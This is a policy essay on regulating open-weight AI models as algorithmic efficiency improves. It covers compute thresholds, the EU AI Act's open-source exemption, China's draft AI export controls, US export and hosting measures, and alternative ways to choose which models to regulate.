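Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given level of performance, because it costs less. The performance effect is that actors get better performance from a given budget, so the leaders advance too. Pilz and colleagues took both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to the amount of training data a model needs.

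In their model, performance *p* depends on compute *b* through the efficiency of the algorithms, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), and compute depends on the money invested, *i*, through the price of hardware, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*). Combining the two gives *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both functions rise over time. The access effect is the fall in the investment needed to reach a fixed performance, and the performance effect is the rise in performance for a fixed investment.

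Three hypothetical developers can afford training runs of 10²⁶, 10²⁵ and 10²³ FLOP, and a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. If only algorithms improve, and they cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, the second developer reaches the capability after 2.1 years and the third after 6.3 years. If they cut it by a factor of 16 each year, the second developer takes 10 months and the third 2.5 years. At either rate, by the time the second developer reaches the capability, the first can train a model that would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods.

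A fixed threshold handles the performance effect fairly well, because the leaders' runs keep growing and stay above it, but it fails on the access effect. To keep covering a particular capability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold by a factor of three each year, and the rule would eventually cover student projects. The regulator could instead cover only the leaders by raising the threshold about fivefold a year, in step with frontier compute. That would exempt models as dangerous as those the rule once covered, which is reasonable only if defenders have prepared by then.

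Pilz and colleagues think defenders can often prepare, because the leaders' better models can find software flaws before weaker models exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where a better model may not find a cure for a disease that a weaker one helped create. The leaders' advantage also shrinks on any task that has a ceiling, because the followers keep improving after the leaders reach it.

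Their basic model assumes that everyone trains their own AI models. Publishing weights removes that step, and Pilz and colleagues call the resulting spread irreversible. Someone who downloads K3 needs no training compute, so the delay in the example above shrinks from years to the time between a lab finishing a model and releasing it.

### The EU's exemption for open models

The AI Act exempts developers of some open-source models from some of its requirements. To qualify, a developer has to release the model under a free licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it, and publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer then doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and customers, or appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. It must still have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

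The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, so a model that crosses 10²⁵ FLOP faces the full set of duties even if its weights are public. This is sensible, but efficiency gains mean that each year a more capable open-weight model can stay below the threshold and keep the exemption. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using evidence such as benchmark results and number of users. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on how often the Commission reviews those models.

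The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can apply these powers to an open-weight model mainly through its original developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a lab that uploads weights to another company's website is still the model's provider. If a Chinese lab published a dangerous model and a cloud company offered it to European customers, the Commission could fine the lab and order it to withdraw the model, but anyone who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

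The cloud company itself becomes a provider if it modifies the model using more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice what DeepSeek used to train V3. Removing a model's trained refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute. A company that builds the model into a product has duties for the product, and it can also take on the duties for the model if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market. A company that only hosts an unmodified copy has few duties for the model.

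### China's draft export controls

China's government has mostly encouraged open release. In July 2026, Xi Jinping urged a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but also warned about AI in the same speech, The Wire China (2026) reported. That week 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation, and China's standards body began drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

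On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of restricted exports. Developers would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten.

The parameter test covers models that the FLOP test misses. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, including K3, and none above 10²⁶ FLOP. But a lab can avoid the parameter test by building a model just under 2 trillion. The third test is very broad, because the ranking can be based on overall performance, usage, safety or training efficiency. A small model could need a licence because it was trained unusually efficiently.

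The draft doesn't ban open release. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the draft exempts technology already in the public domain and that open-source technologies may qualify for automatic authorisation. Customers abroad could keep using a restricted model through an app or API, but installing it on foreign servers would count as an export. The rules for first publishing a new model are the least settled, because its weights aren't yet public at that point.

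The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal. One part has applied since October, requiring exporters to register any listed technology before exporting it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) includes licensing model weights to foreign users among the cases covered. The law firm warns companies not to rely yet on the exemptions, which are also still in draft.

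The ministry says its reason is safety, above all preventing the misuse of AI against critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Kendra Schaefer, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told the Trivium China Podcast in July that a permanent ban on exporting open models would give up the most momentum China had ever gained. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a sign that Beijing could stop the flow of open models if it chose. That seems right, because an authorisation that is automatic today can become discretionary without a new law. The draft also gives labs a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

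### What Washington can and can't restrict

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration later dropped, required licences to export the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. It exempted open weights, as Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) noted, so it applied only to models whose developers already kept the weights private.

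The Commerce Department can cut off access to a closed model, but not to a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter saying the company needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both off for all its customers because it couldn't check every user's nationality. In July, Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reported that Fable had returned on the 1st with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

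After K3 came out in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese labs that distilled American models. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote that some companies seemed certain to be added to the Entity List. By September the government was reportedly also considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and more than 230 companies and organisations had signed a letter opposing broad restrictions, according to Lawfare.

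None of this had happened by November. Reuters then reported a milder plan that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to the report, carried in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials had stopped short of any punitive action and the plan might not go ahead. Two House committee chairmen are investigating companies that use the models.

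The law partly explains this caution. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, points out that an Entity List designation restricts exports to a company but doesn't stop Americans from downloading what it has published. A ban under emergency economic powers would face an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 action against TikTok. Stout opposes these restrictions, but the legal obstacles exist regardless of his views. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* adds that a company that needs a contract with Moonshot to sell K3's output is easier to regulate than one that downloads a file.

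The US government also wants American open models to compete. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more of them, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a policy of procurement bans and support for domestic alternatives. American open models include Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam.

### Does a chip shortage lead to open release?

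Chip controls may slow a lab that is short of chips and also make it more likely to publish its weights, because it can't serve customers itself. If so, the controls would delay dangerous capabilities but weaken oversight of them. The Decoder reports, however, that Dean W. Ball of OpenAI attributed only 25 per cent of Beijing's tolerance for open release to the chip shortage, and the rest to strategic blindness about the risks of AI.

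He also conflated Moonshot's decision to publish its weights with the government's decision to allow it. A lack of chips could explain the first decision, but it doesn't explain the second.

If the chip shortage were the main reason labs publish their models, labs with more chips should publish less. ByteDance fits this pattern because it keeps its best models closed. But Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, released its main Qwen models openly for years, as did Meta in the United States, which had all the chips it wanted. Moonshot ran short of capacity for K3, but it had announced the release of the weights before it paused subscriptions. It may have expected the shortage when it made that announcement.

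The timing also fits poorly with the idea that scarcity leads labs to release models openly. Chips were short from late 2022, but the wave of open releases came in 2025, and ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* explains it as an attempt to match DeepSeek's worldwide impact. By April 2026 labs were closing models because they needed revenue, partly to pay for chips. A shortage can therefore push labs either to release models openly or to charge for access.

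Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) goes further and calls the shortage of chips for serving users a myth, arguing that China has too much computing capacity. That may be true of the country as a whole but not of Moonshot, because spare capacity in a distant data centre with weak chips can't run a model that needs 64 linked accelerators.

A weaker version of Ball's claim holds up. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, an analyst named Chan says that limited compute makes open release more attractive but doesn't fully explain it. Outside hosts can serve the model on American chips when export controls keep the lab from serving it, and the lab can still sell its own access. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted* (2026) notes that the strategy moved much of the cost onto Western infrastructure companies.

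For policy, the size of the two effects matters more than whether they exist. Halving a lab's compute puts it about three months further behind the frontier. Persuading it to keep a model closed means it can still monitor use and withdraw the model, but this helps only until another lab openly releases an equally capable one, which has lately also taken months. Because several open-weight labs have similarly capable models, one lab's decision makes little difference to what attackers can download. The case for loosening chip controls to discourage openness is therefore weak. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* that responding to better Chinese models by selling China more compute would be "actively suicidal". More chips would also help the labs build better models, and nothing would oblige them to keep those closed.

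The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad will test Ball's argument. If he is right, labs that lose rented capacity should rely more on open weights than labs that own their chips do. China's export controls could hide the effect by making open release harder for both groups.

### Other ways to choose which models to regulate

| Trigger | What better algorithms do to it | Other weakness |
|---|---|---|
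| Training compute | More capable models fit under the line | Misses specialised models such as biology tools |
| Total parameters | Smaller models match larger ones | Developers can design around it |
| Place in a global ranking | Little, since the ranking moves with the field | Drops older models that are still dangerous |
| Capability test | Nothing | Results depend on how hard the testers try |
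| Service to many users | More people can run a model without a host | Misses private use |

A capability test measures what regulators care about. Just Security proposes basing how each model is released on its risks, which would treat a strong model trained with little compute like any other strong model. But a regulator can test a model only once it exists, and for open weights the test must happen before the weights are published. Developers also need a way to know when they must submit a model.

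A compute threshold still works for that purpose if it is low and the first duty it triggers is light. AISI spent about $46 on tokens for each attempt at its simulated network attack with GLM-5.2, so ten attempts would cost about $460, compared with millions of dollars for a large training run. Expert staff cost much more than the tokens, but a law could still require a short set of tests from every developer above, say, 10²⁴ FLOP and reserve the expensive duties for models that do well on them. The threshold would still need lowering as methods improve, but a threefold error would matter less than it does when every duty depends on a single threshold.

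Duties on hosts apply when a model is used rather than when it is trained. Stout argues that companies providing access to a model can often prevent misuse at the lowest cost, because they see accounts, payments and patterns of requests. He mainly means closed labs whose models others distil, but a cloud company serving K3 sees the same information. A duty to monitor for attacks would apply equally to Chinese and American models. The reported plan to make hosts liable for Chinese models would depend on where a model came from, and it could push customers towards hosts abroad or private copies that nobody monitors.

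Under President Biden, the US government proposed requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs, but the rule never took effect.

Efficiency also weakens oversight through hosts. Few people can run K3 on their own machines, but once a model with K3's hacking skills fits on a single server, the people a host would most want to monitor can buy a server and avoid the host.
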